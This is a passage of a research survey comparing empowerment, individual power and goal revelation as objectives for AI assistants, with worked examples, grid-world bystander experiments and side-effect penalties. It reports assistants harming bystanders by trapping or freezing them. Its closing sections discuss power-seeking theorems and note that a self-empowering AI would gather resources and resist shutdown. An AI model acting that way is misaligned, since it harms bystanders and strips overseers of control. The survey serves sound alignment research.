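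The theorem also needs two assumptions about the world. *Skill coverage* means that goals are spread evenly over the states: one unit of reward is divided among them, with every division equally likely. Real goals are more concentrated. With ten states, the chance that any one holds more than half the reward is only 2%, so the assumption gives little weight to people who mainly want one thing. It also depends on how a designer divides the world into states. With four rooms, each gets a quarter of the reward on average, but recording the kitchen as two states, one for each side of the table, raises its share to two fifths. Myers and colleagues say the argument can work for other distributions if it includes a correction for states that people are more likely to value.

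*Ergodicity* means that every state has some chance of occurring if the person and the assistant behave in a suitable way. The proof relies on the stronger assumption that, once we know the person's goal, the distant future does not depend on what they do now. This holds in a game that keeps restarting, but not in ordinary life, where breaking something, having a child or dying can't be undone. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the irreversible choices that cause an empowerment-maximising assistant the most trouble.

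The published proof also appears to have a gap. Myers and colleagues show that a choice between options worth from 0 to 1 can reveal at most (β/e)² nats about a person's goal. They then tighten this limit by multiplying it by the square of the average reward, without showing that the information falls by as much. Suppose one of two options is worth 1 to the person, the other is worth 0, and β = 1. The person picks the better option 73% of the time, so their choice reveals 0.11 nats about which one it is, which exceeds the tighter limit of 0.07. The theorem might still hold with a different constant or proof. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses the same inequality for language model agents and refers to Myers and colleagues for the detailed proof.

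Ji and colleagues' newer guarantee avoids some of these problems. It concerns how well an agent can adapt to a reward it learns of later. Their agent uses whichever of its skills is best for the new reward, so the result needs no model of imperfect choice. They also scale the random rewards so that splitting a state in two makes no difference. But they still assume that no kind of reward is more likely than another, and their result is about a single agent, not a person with an assistant.

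### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of reaching goals, so they measure people's ability to reach goals directly. Their robot starts from a list of goals that a person might have and calculates the person's capability to reach each one, without trying to find out which goal the person has.

A goal g is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. If the current state s is one of them, the capability C(s, g) is 1. Otherwise,

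C(s, g) = γ × average of C(s′, g),

where s′ is the next state and the average assumes that the person acts as someone with goal g would. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so a goal that the person is certain to reach in two steps has a capability of 0.98 if γ = 0.99. If everything ends before they reach the goal, the capability is 0.

*Individual power* combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

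I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2. A person who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, as with empowerment. The logarithm makes power over unrelated things add up, so someone with 1 bit of power over a lamp and 2 bits over a choice of rooms has 3 bits.

The exponent makes individual power higher when a person can reliably get the outcome they choose. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. Suppose one button takes a person to the kitchen or the study at random, and another takes them to the bedroom or the bathroom at random. Empowerment is 1 bit, the same as for two buttons that each lead to a fixed room. Individual power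 is log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits for the random buttons and 1 bit for the fixed ones.

The next table shows both measures for the four-button panel from the earlier examples, ignoring delay and excluding the starting position from the goals.

| What the buttons do | Capability for each room | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each leads to its own room | 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Each leads to its own room, but the person's hand slips three times in ten | 0.7 | 2 bits | 0.97 bits |
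| All lead to the kitchen | 1 for the kitchen, 0 for the rest | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| All lead to a random room | 0.25 | 0 bits | −2 bits |

Empowerment is the same whether or not the person's hand slips. Heitzig and Potham chose 2 as the exponent so that a situation left entirely to chance would score as far below zero as full control scores above it (bottom row). In their full system, every state belongs to some goal, so the person has always reached at least one goal and individual power cannot be negative.

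Individual power can still fall when an assistant helps a person get what they want. If the person only wants to go to the kitchen and the assistant always takes them there, their capability for the kitchen rises from 0.7 to 1, but they can no longer reach the other three rooms, so their individual power falls from 0.97 bits to 0.

Accounting for human mistakes changes how many options an assistant should offer. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person chooses from a menu and wants only one item on it. With β = 3, the measures compare as follows.

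| Items on the menu | Chance of choosing the right one | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 2.00 bits | 1.60 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 4.25 bits | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 6.64 bits | 1.51 bits |

A robot that maximises empowerment would keep adding items, while one that maximises individual power would stop at about 19. Heitzig and Potham describe stopping there as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but with that many items the person still gets the wrong one almost half the time. This is because individual power can be higher when a person has a chance of satisfying many different wishes, even if they often fail.

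For a single choice, Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as high as empowerment if the exponent is 1, the goals are the possible outcomes and the person makes no mistakes. For example, the faulty lamp that does the opposite one time in ten gives 0.53 bits of empowerment and log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits of individual power. The inequality no longer holds when people make mistakes, as in the slipping-hand example.

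### What an outcome reveals about a goal

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig connect empowerment to individual power through a quantity they call *goal revelation*. Suppose an observer knows that a person has one of N goals, considers them all equally likely, and watches what happens. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and the path the world takes, which is the average number of bits the observer learns about the goal. It is at most log₂ N. At the panel with four working buttons, the observer learns 2 bits from watching a person who never slips. If all the buttons lead to the kitchen, the observer learns nothing about the goal.

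Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

Directed information serves as effective empowerment here. The last inequality holds because empowerment is the maximum directed information over every possible way of behaving, including the person's actual one.

Goal revelation can't exceed directed information because the goal affects the world only through what the person does. The difference between them is influence unrelated to the goal. For example, a person who wants to get to the kitchen might toss a coin to choose between two routes. Their actions then add 1 bit of variation to the path, but an observer can't use that bit to infer where they want to go.

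Ordinary mutual information would not work in this step, because people react to what they see. Suppose a lamp flickers at random and the person says "good" if it is in the state they wanted. An observer who sees the lamp and hears the remark can work out what the person wanted, although the remark had no effect on the lamp. Directed information leaves out such reactions, because it counts only the information that actions give about later states.

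The floor comes from the fact that people who usually get what they want are easy to read. An observer can guess that the person wanted whatever they ended up with. If individual power is high, this guess must usually be right, and a standard result called Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain. The floor is

B = log₂ N − h(x) − x log₂(N − 1), with x = 1 − 2^I / N.

Here x is the highest possible rate of wrong guesses, and h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. With four goals, each with a capability of 0.9, and an exponent of 1, x is 0.1 and the floor is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits. If x is so high that the observer could do no better than guess at random, the floor is zero. The result also requires that no path achieves more than one goal, because the observer could not tell from such a path which goal the person wanted.

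A person who can reliably reach each of these four goals therefore has at least 1.37 bits of empowerment. The chain does not guarantee that a person with that much empowerment can reliably reach the goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct two cases to show how badly this converse can fail.

### A board of useless switches

A person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms and wants to enter one of them. A board on the wall has seven switches that do nothing except change position. At each of three steps, the person can head for a room, flip one switch or wait. A robot can either let the switches move and keep the doors locked, or open the doors and freeze the switches.

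| | Switches work | Doors work |
|---|---|---|
| Different paths the person can produce | 512 | 13 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Capability for each room | 0 | 1 |

With the switches, the person has eight distinguishable options at each step, since they can flip any of the seven or leave them all alone. This gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 paths. With the doors, they can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay in the hall throughout, which gives 13 paths. A robot that maximises empowerment would therefore lock every room the person might want and leave them with the switches. It would make the same choice if it counted only final states, because the switches can end in 64 positions (6 bits) and the person in 5 places (2.32 bits).

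With four rooms, a board with just five switches is enough to make the empowerment-maximising robot choose wrongly at any horizon. Each extra switch or step strengthens its preference for the board.

Effective empowerment works better, at least at first. A person who keeps trying the doors and never touches the board has no effective empowerment when the doors are locked. When the doors work, the person has 2 bits from the viewpoint of an observer who does not know which room the person wants. But if the person gets bored and flips switches at random, their effective empowerment with the board can rise to 9 bits.

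The designer could also leave the switches out of the calculation, as Ji, Lin and colleagues did with their simulated ant's joints, but only if the designer already knows that nobody cares about the switches.

### An interface that swaps the outcomes

Suppose a heating panel has two buttons, one for warmer and one for cooler. It does what the person asks nine times in ten and otherwise shows an error message. A change in temperature reveals what the person wanted, but the error message doesn't, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. An electrician then swaps the wires, so asking for heat brings cold air and asking for cold brings hot air.

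| | Correct wiring | Swapped wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Capability for each goal | 0.9 | 0 |
| Floor from individual power | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

An observer who knows about the swap can infer the person's goal from the outcome just as accurately as before. Mutual information depends only on whether different goals lead to different outcomes, not on whether the person gets the outcome they want. An assistant that maximised either goal revelation or empowerment would therefore have no reason to correct the wiring.

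The zero in the table assumes that people keep following the button labels. A real person would probably notice the swap and start pressing the opposite button, which would bring their capability back to 0.9. So whether individual power detects the fault depends on how the robot expects people to behave.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that Reddy, Levine and Dragan had already met this problem in software that learns to interpret a user's commands, where shuffling the keys leaves the information in each command unchanged. Reddy and colleagues solved it by also rewarding consistency in how users respond to a situation, on the assumption that people give more erratic commands when the controls make no sense to them. A capability-based measure doesn't require this assumption, but using it requires knowing what the user wanted each command to do.

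### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed both cases to make the measures disagree. To test more ordinary conditions, they generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person makes a single choice among eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. The person's goal is one of these outcomes, and they take the action most likely to produce it.

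On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits. Learning the goal completely would take 2.32 bits. Most of the shortfall came from chance, which made outcomes an unreliable guide to the person's action. A smaller part arose because two goals sometimes had the same best action, so even a record of the action would not have distinguished them.

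The table shows how closely the measures' rankings of states from best to worst matched. The first column of figures gives the share of pairs of states that both measures put in the same order, calculated from the reported rank correlations.

| Measures | Pairs in the same order | Same best state out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 88% | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and floor | 81% | 41.8% |
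| Empowerment and floor | 79% | Not reported |

Two unrelated measures would pick the same best state out of 50 only 2% of the time, so the agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they compare it to a coin flip. The misses were also usually small. On average, the state with the most goal revelation ranked above 98% of the others for empowerment. The comparison between empowerment and the floor is the most relevant to whether empowerment helps people get what they want, because the floor rises and falls with individual power. Between two states picked at random from one of these environments, the one with more empowerment gives the person more individual power about four times in five.

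That figure is probably too optimistic for the world outside the simulation. These environments have no equivalent of the useless switches, because every outcome is something the person might want. They also have no equivalent of the swapped wires, because the person knows exactly what each action does and never makes a mistake. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that adding either could reduce the agreement to zero. Agreement between empowerment and goal revelation also fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew, and real environments have far more than eight actions and five outcomes.

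According to the paper, Anthropic's language model Claude drafted the text, carried out the derivations and wrote the code under the direction of one of the researchers, and Google's Gemini and other instances of Claude looked for errors. The two counterexamples are small enough to check by hand, and the simulation code is public.

### The price of measuring success

Individual power gives the right answer about the switches and the swapped wires because it includes a list of goals and a model of the person, both of which empowerment was meant to do without.

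In the switches example, the result depends mostly on the list of goals. If every possible three-step path counted as a goal, and the person could carry out any path they chose, individual power without discounting would be the same as empowerment, at 9 bits with the board and 3.70 with the doors. Heitzig and Potham propose something close to this in an appendix, treating every possible state, or every possible continuation of events, as a goal. They aim to avoid distortions in a hand-written list, but the change would make the robot prefer the board again.

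Those distortions can change which option a robot prefers. Suppose a list has one entry each for the bedroom, the bathroom and the study, but ten for different things to do in the kitchen. Opening only the kitchen gives log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, while opening the other three rooms gives log₂ 3 = 1.58. A robot with this list would favour the kitchen because somebody described it in more detail. The robot could also block a goal that is missing from the list without lowering its score. Du and colleagues' goal-inferring assistant failed in a similar way when its list left out the true goal, but unlike that assistant, a robot using this measure with a complete list never has to guess which entry is correct.

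Errors in the model of the person can matter just as much. In the menu example, the best length is about e^β − 1 items, so the robot should offer 6 items if β is 2 and 54 if it is 4. Someone has to estimate β, which may vary with the person's mood or tiredness. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham also have the robot assume that people expect it to take the worst action it has not ruled out. They say they chose this assumption to give the robot a reason to make promises, not because it is realistic. A capability calculated this way may differ from what an actual person could achieve.

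Empowerment also requires such choices, since leaving the switches out of the sensor is much the same decision as leaving them off the list of goals. Using capacity does, however, avoid the need to predict how people behave.

Another approach is to record whether people succeed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second floor for goal revelation that requires only two figures from past interactions: how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing, and how often an outcome would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. If people reach their goal 80% of the time and chance alone would satisfy one in four, goal revelation is at least

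0.8 log₂(0.8/0.25) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.75) = 0.96 bits.

This floor allows goals to overlap and needs no model of the person, but somebody must label what each person was trying to do. It also has to be read alongside the success rate, because the formula would give 0.42 bits if people never reached their goals. Outcomes that consistently miss a goal also carry information about it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the floor for monitoring a system but not for training one, since a system rewarded for a measurement is likely to corrupt it.

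Heitzig and Potham also mention a compromise between individual power and goal inference, in which the robot gives more weight to goals that the person seems likely to have. In the four-button example, a person whose hand slips three times in ten has a capability of 0.7 for every room, so the weighted sum of squared capabilities is 0.49. If the robot always takes them to the kitchen instead, the sum equals the probability it gives to the kitchen, so it would take over as soon as it was more than 49% sure they wanted to go there. At 60%, taking over would raise the robot's score from 0.49 to 0.60 but lower the person's chance of ending up in the room they want from 70% to 60%.

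## What happens to others when an assistant empowers one person?

Assistants in homes and hospitals work around people other than the one they help. A robot that works for a nurse shares the ward with patients, visitors and other staff, and its reward may not account for any of them. Yang and colleagues built small grid worlds to test whether raising one person's empowerment lowers a bystander's. They cite Henry Evans, who is quadriplegic and both uses and researches assistive robots. He has said that patients won't use a device regularly unless it also makes their caregivers' lives much easier. If he is right, harming a bystander such as a caregiver can also harm the person the assistant serves.

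### Measuring the bystander's loss

*Bystander disempowerment* is the fall in the bystander's effective empowerment relative to a reference policy for the assistant:

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant),

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over time. If a bystander would have 2 bits at each of ten steps with the reference assistant and has 1.5 with the trained one, D is 5 bits. A negative D means that the bystander gained.

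Empowering one person doesn't always harm others. If a robot unblocks a hallway that two people use, both gain. Harm to a bystander is unavoidable only if every policy that gives the person the most empowerment leaves the bystander worse off than the reference would. If just some of those policies harm the bystander, an assistant that considers only the person has no reason to avoid them, so the result depends on which policy it happens to learn.

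### The experiment

The main experiment used five-by-five grids containing walls, movable blocks, a person, a bystander and an assistant. The person and the bystander each earned an independent reward for reaching a goal. Both were programs that planned a path to their goals, and neither could move blocks. The empowerment-maximising assistant could not see anyone's goal.

Yang and colleagues gave the assistant four levels of capability. In the first two, it had a body and could move only the blocks next to it, either by pushing alone or by pushing and pulling. In the last two, it had no body and could move any block on the grid, and in the fourth it could also freeze the bystander in place. They generated 100 random layouts for each level, measured empowerment over three steps, and compared the assistant with one that acted at random.

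The layouts were a biased sample of possible rooms. The generator started the person in a cell with few open neighbours, put blocks beside them, and kept the other blocks away from the bystander's shortest path. The person therefore needed help from the start, while the bystander had a clear route and more to lose.

The assistant also used a rough estimate of empowerment. For each of the person's possible first actions, it simulated many short futures in which everyone, including the assistant, moved at random after that action. It then calculated how much information the first action gave about where the person ended up. Suppose someone in a long corridor can step left or right three times. They can end in four different cells, so their capacity is 2 bits, but their first step followed by two random ones gives only 0.31 bits. The first version of the paper calls an estimate based on random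 actions a lower bound on effective empowerment. That isn't true in general, because someone who always takes the same action has no effective empowerment, while the estimate can still be positive.

The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the person's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Move adjacent blocks (two versions) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
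| Move any block | 31% | 58% |
| Move any block and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of assistant do not differ significantly in either of the first two versions, but they do in the other two (p < 0.001, chi-square test with 100 layouts in each group). According to the appendix, an assistant that maximises the person's chance of reaching their goal can observe that goal. The right-hand column therefore probably shows the best case for goal inference, in which the assistant never guesses wrong.

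An assistant that pursued the person's actual goal did at least as much harm to the bystander as one that pursued the person's empowerment, so the harm isn't peculiar to empowerment. Both assistants worked for one person, and neither reward gave the bystander any weight. But the percentages count layouts, so a slight loss counts the same as a severe one. They also apply to crowded grids in which the person starts out hemmed in, and don't estimate how often a robot would harm bystanders in a real home.

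### Four ways to do harm

Yang and colleagues describe four ways in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

- It stood on the bystander's goal. An assistant that doesn't know where the goals are can do this by accident. The bystander loses only one cell they could have reached, so their empowerment hardly changes, but they can no longer get what they want.
- It built a bottleneck, for example by moving a block out of the person's way and into a passage that the bystander needed.
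- It left the bystander trapped. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the block again by chance, so leaving it there counts as a loss compared with the reference.
- It froze the bystander.

The low figure of 27% for the empowerment-maximising assistant that could freeze people depends on how it modelled the bystander. In its simulated futures, the bystander wanders at random and stays near where they started, which obstructs the person about as much as standing still, so freezing the bystander gains little. A real bystander walks towards a goal, sometimes across the person's path. An assistant rewarded when the person reaches their destination learns from these encounters, and because freezing carries no penalty, even a slight advantage makes it worthwhile. With a more accurate model of the bystander, the empowerment-maximising assistant might freeze them more often.

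### What the first version found

In the version of *When Empowerment Disempowers* first posted in November 2025, Yang and colleagues began with four hand-designed grids, one for each of the four capabilities. They tried four rewards on each: the empowerment estimate, Du and colleagues' variance proxy, and Franzmeyer and colleagues' discrete and entropic versions of choice. The assistant disempowered the bystander in all sixteen combinations of grid and reward.

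In the first grid, the assistant freed the person from a corner by pushing a box into the hallway that the bystander used. It could have helped the person just as much by stepping aside. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did. This is the avoidable kind of harm, where an equally helpful policy would have spared the bystander.

Taking away the assistant's ability to pull made it less useful to the person but left it about as harmful to the bystander. This is evidence against the simplest precaution, giving the assistant fewer abilities. In the grid with freezing, the assistant froze the bystander more and more often as training went on, for four steps each time.

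At that stage, Yang and colleagues suspected that disempowerment was a fundamental property of empowerment-based assistance when several people are present. But they acknowledged that it doesn't occur in every layout and that they had designed theirs to contain a bottleneck. The random layouts support the more modest claim that the harm is common but not inevitable, since an empowerment-maximising assistant avoided it in 44% to 73% of them, depending on what it could do.

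### Counting the bystander too

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the person's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues call this joint empowerment and credit the idea to van der Heiden and colleagues, who in fact scored the group as a single agent instead of adding up separate scores.

Yang and colleagues tested the sum on layouts in which an assistant that considered only the person had disempowered the bystander. This had happened in 106 of 110 layouts (96%), far above the rates for random layouts, because all 110 were variations on the hand-designed hallway grid. The researchers moved the goal and the key that each person had to collect, but kept the walls, the blocks and everyone's starting position, so the layouts all have the same bottleneck. In the four exceptions, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box.

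With joint empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose during training in 52% of the 106 layouts and showed no significant change in the other 48%. An appendix instead gives 51 layouts with a rise and 55 without, which would reverse the percentages. Either way, the changes were small. Where the bystander gained, their empowerment ended 2.08% above its level with a random assistant. In the other layouts, it ended 0.59% below that level, which could be due to chance.

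The bystander also earned more reward than with the assistant that considered only the person, but the person earned significantly less. In the original hallway grid, both still did better than with a random assistant, so the person lost only part of the benefit of having help. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, a short abstract from earlier in 2025, had announced extensions that let an assistant empower one person without harming another. The later results mostly support this claim for the bystander, but the abstract doesn't mention the person's loss of reward.

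Yang and colleagues leave open whether an assistant should help its user less to avoid restricting other people. A hospital might well want a robot that helps a nurse a little less but never shuts a patient in. Someone who has bought a robot to help them out of bed may not accept less help for the sake of others.

### Who counts, and for how much?

To account for bystanders, an assistant has to know who they are and what each of them can do. Yang and colleagues consider this unrealistic when there are many bystanders. It is even harder for a chatbot, because the people it affects may not be present. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on language-model assistants, describes a case in which someone impersonated a user and had the assistant broadcast false claims about another person. It also describes families who share an assistant,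 where parents can read their children's prompts and the children lose control over conversations that would otherwise be private. A measure based on where people can walk would not detect either of these losses.

Once the designer has a list of people, the designer needs a rule for combining their scores. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) compares several rules. The agent's reward includes the rewards others can expect, multiplied by a "caring coefficient" that sets how much each of them matters. In one experiment, two agents must each build a box in a workshop with only one key. The table shows their total rewards, which are negative because each step subtracts a point.

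| Weight on the other agent | What the caring agent does | Its reward | The other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| From 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 |

If the first agent returns the key, it loses one point and saves the other agent 90, so even a tiny weight is enough to make it return the key. A large weight can lead an agent to harm others. In another example, an agent cares so much about a neighbour's garden that it fences the garden off, which forces a third agent to take a longer route.

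Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, so a point of reward for one person may not be comparable with a point for another. Empowerment scores may not be comparable either, even though they are all measured in bits, because a person's score also rises when a designer describes their surroundings in more detail.

Even when people's scores can be compared, the choice of rule matters. Suppose a trapped person has 0 bits of power and a bystander has 2 bits. An assistant can leave things as they are or carry out one of three plans.

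| Plan | Person | Bystander | Sum | Worst-off | Sum without credit for gains | Heitzig and Potham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | **2** | −0.32 |
| A | 4 | 0 | **4** | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | **1** | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.27** |

Each rule ranks a different option highest, marked in bold. Under the plain sum, which Yang and colleagues used, an assistant would leave the bystander with nothing if the person gained enough. The worst-off rule counts only the power of whoever has least, so an assistant following it would give up any amount of the person's power to raise the bystander's slightly. The sum without credit for gains, also from *Be Considerate*, falls when someone loses power but doesn't rise when someone gains it. It suits a machine that should avoid disturbing people, but an assistant following it would have no reason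 to free the person.

The last column uses the formula that Heitzig and Potham propose for the power of a whole population:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over everyone, I is each person's individual power, and ξ, which is 1 in the table, sets how strongly the formula protects those with least. They derive it from a list of requirements. For example, it should not matter who is who, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise the total, as long as their ranks don't reverse. Adding someone with unlimited power should change nothing.

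The formula can rule out some trade-offs. If everyone has 1 bit of power and one person loses theirs, no gain to k others can make up for it when k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, no amount of power for one other person is enough, but two others could compensate if, for instance, both end up with more than 2 bits. With ξ = 3, even unlimited power for seven others would not be enough. Heitzig and Potham accept that this may look extreme and defend it as a way to give everyone minimal rights. They also expect a robot with this objective to be even less willing to give someone the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves.

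The same formula can also give a lower score when a person is added, even if nobody loses anything. Two people with 1 bit each have a P of 0, and adding a third person with 1 bit lowers it to −0.58. A robot that compared futures with different populations could therefore prefer the one with fewer people. Heitzig and Potham do not resolve this, and they expect problems of population ethics, and of deciding who counts as human, to arise when the system is very large.

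### Comparison with measures of side effects

Researchers had already tried to stop agents from doing unintended damage, without considering empowerment or assistance. One of their measures is *relative reachability*, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) propose in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, and averages the loss of access over all states s:

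d = average of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

R is how easily the agent can reach s, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain and immediate). The agent loses reward in proportion to d.

The choice of baseline can harm a bystander. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, in which nobody has eaten the sushi, the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent an irreversible change. If the baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing, it leaves the dish alone, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But with that second baseline, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of the belt may put it back afterwards, since the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each step with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

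*Attainable utility preservation* generalises relative reachability from reaching states to earning rewards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra reward functions that it doesn't pursue. For each one, they compare how much reward the agent could still earn after an action with how much it could earn after doing nothing:

penalty = Σ |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|.

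Here Q is the highest total reward the agent could achieve from then on. The penalty covers gains in Q as well as losses, partly so that the agent has no incentive to resist being switched off. Even five randomly chosen reward functions were enough to discourage side effects. Some tests checked whether the agent avoided bumping into a person pacing back and forth, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

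Both measures are based on what the agent itself can still do, so they protect other people only to the extent that those people's prospects depend on the same things. This protection can fail in the hallway grid. An assistant that can pull the box back can still reach every state, so its relative reachability penalty is zero without discounting for delay, but the bystander can't move boxes and is stuck. If the assistant can only push, the box may be impossible to retrieve and the penalty is positive, although the bystander is no worse off than in the first case. Bystander disempowerment captures the loss in both cases because it is based on the bystander's actions.

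Penalising a fall in a bystander's empowerment also has a weakness that the older measures lack. Krakovna and colleagues considered a penalty on lost empowerment but rejected it, because an agent could destroy one option and replace it with another. If it swapped the sushi for a vase, empowerment could stay the same. Similarly, an assistant might shut a bystander out of their bedroom and open a store cupboard instead. The bystander could reach as many rooms as before, so their empowerment would not fall. Relative reachability, calculated with the bystander's abilities in place of the agent's, would count the loss of the bedroom and give no credit for the cupboard.

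Turner and colleagues add that empowerment is too sensitive to how a designer encodes the actions. Adding a duplicate action doesn't change capacity, but it can change an estimate that treats all actions as equally likely, like the one Yang and colleagues used.

Designers could combine the two approaches by penalising the assistant for a bystander's losses while rewarding it only for the person's gains. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to any scoring function, seemingly including one based on a bystander's prospects. Its method also adjusts the strength of the penalty during use, with guarantees on how often violations occur. In the hallway, even a weak penalty would lead the assistant to step aside rather than push the box, since both help the person equally. Joint empowerment, by contrast, also rewards the assistant for raising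 the bystander's empowerment above where it started, which can draw it away from the person it is meant to help.

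## Could empowerment serve as the objective of a capable AI system?

People want different things, but nearly all of them can use health, money, knowledge and freedom of movement. An AI system that protected and widened people's options might therefore serve almost everyone without learning what any of them value. Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for this approach in AI systems more capable than humans. Cannell expects options to remain useful. He thinks the human values that differ most from empowerment are the most likely to change, so building today's version of them into a powerful system could be disastrous.

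The argument relies on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. A painter and a politician both do better if they are alive, informed and solvent.

### From goals to options, and back

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define an agent's power in a state as the reward it could earn from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. This is a different quantity from empowerment, which is measured in bits. Suppose an agent must choose between a left path that leads to one final state and a right path that leads to a choice of three others. If the rewards for all four states are drawn independently from the same distribution, the highest is on the right for 75% of reward functions, and in those cases an optimal agent goes right.

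The general proof uses symmetry instead of random draws. Any reward function can be turned into others by swapping the rewards between states in every possible way. If the right branch contains a copy of everything on the left, plus more, most of the swapped versions favour going right or are indifferent. The theorem requires a finite environment with this kind of symmetry and an agent that acts optimally in it. The version about final states, as at the fork, applies to agents that maximise their long-run average reward. These results don't establish what a trained system will do, because training may not produce an optimal policy and designers don't pick reward functions at random.

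Turner and colleagues show that pursuing a goal usually involves keeping options open. Cannell needs the converse, that keeping options open usually serves the goal. At the fork, an assistant that maximised options would send everyone right, including the quarter of people whose best outcome is on the left. The others would still have to pick one of the three final states and give up the other two, and the assistant would have no reason to help them do it.

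Let β be the weight of each year's reward relative to the year before. Cannell argues that as β approaches 1, so that the long term matters more, the plans that maximise empowerment become the same as the plans that best serve a person's own values, for a wide class of values. Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish this, and a savings example shows a problem when β is close to 1. Suppose someone's money grows by 5% a year and they enjoy it only when they spend it. Spending it after n years is worth (1.05β)ⁿ times as much as spending it today. If β is 0.94, each year of waiting lowers the value by 1.3%, so they should spend the money now. If β is 0.99, each year of waiting raises the value by 4%, so it is always better to wait another year. Empowerment and the person's values then both favour waiting, but someone who always waits never enjoys the money.

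### Whose options count

An AI that maximised its own empowerment would gather resources and resist shutdown regardless of what people wanted. Cannell describes an AI that maximises human empowerment as almost identical in design. Both learn a model of the world, predict where different plans would lead, and locate themselves and other agents in those predicted futures. They differ in whether they score each future by their own empowerment or by people's.

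He uses this similarity to make an argument about the burden of proof. He says that almost any technical reason why a human-empowering AI couldn't work would also stop a self-empowering AI from working. This is plausible for problems that both face, such as estimating capacity over long horizons, but less plausible for errors in the estimate. An AI that slightly misjudges its own empowerment can still gain most of the power within reach and be dangerous, whereas one that slightly misjudges people's empowerment may destroy the option they cared about most.

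One commenter on the essay doubted three claims that the proposal depends on: that a capable AI will have a robust concept of empowerment, that training can make it pursue that concept on people's behalf, and that the result would be good. Most of us have no idea how to spend a trillion dollars on empowering a pet turtle as much as possible, so our everyday concept of empowerment may not extend to strange futures. Training could also go wrong. An AI that learned to find people's helplessness unpleasant might help them, but it might equally stop thinking about them or stop counting them as people who matter. Cannell agreed that getting a system to pursue the right goal is a fundamental problem, and replied that anyone building a selfish AI would have to solve it too.

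### Spending power

Charlie Steiner objected in the same discussion that an AI maximising his power would oppose his using it, because he might use it up. Cannell answered that much of what looks like using up power converts it into another kind. A dinner with friends turns money into social ties, and a submarine trip turns it into knowledge and a good story. He accepted that an expensive meal eaten alone is a real loss of empowerment, and the "almost" in his title refers to such cases. He would have the AI learn people's short-term wishes directly and use empowerment in place of their long-term wishes, which he considers much harder to learn.

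This hybrid needs a boundary between the short and the long term. Another commenter pointed out that the assistant is short-sighted if the boundary is too near and never lets people stop saving if it is too far. The commenter cited Du and colleagues' copilot, which kept hovering when its empowerment bonus was too high. Cannell attributed the hovering to the game's short horizon. A real lander would run out of fuel and crash, while a pilot who landed safely could have years of mission ahead, so a calculation over a longer period would favour landing.

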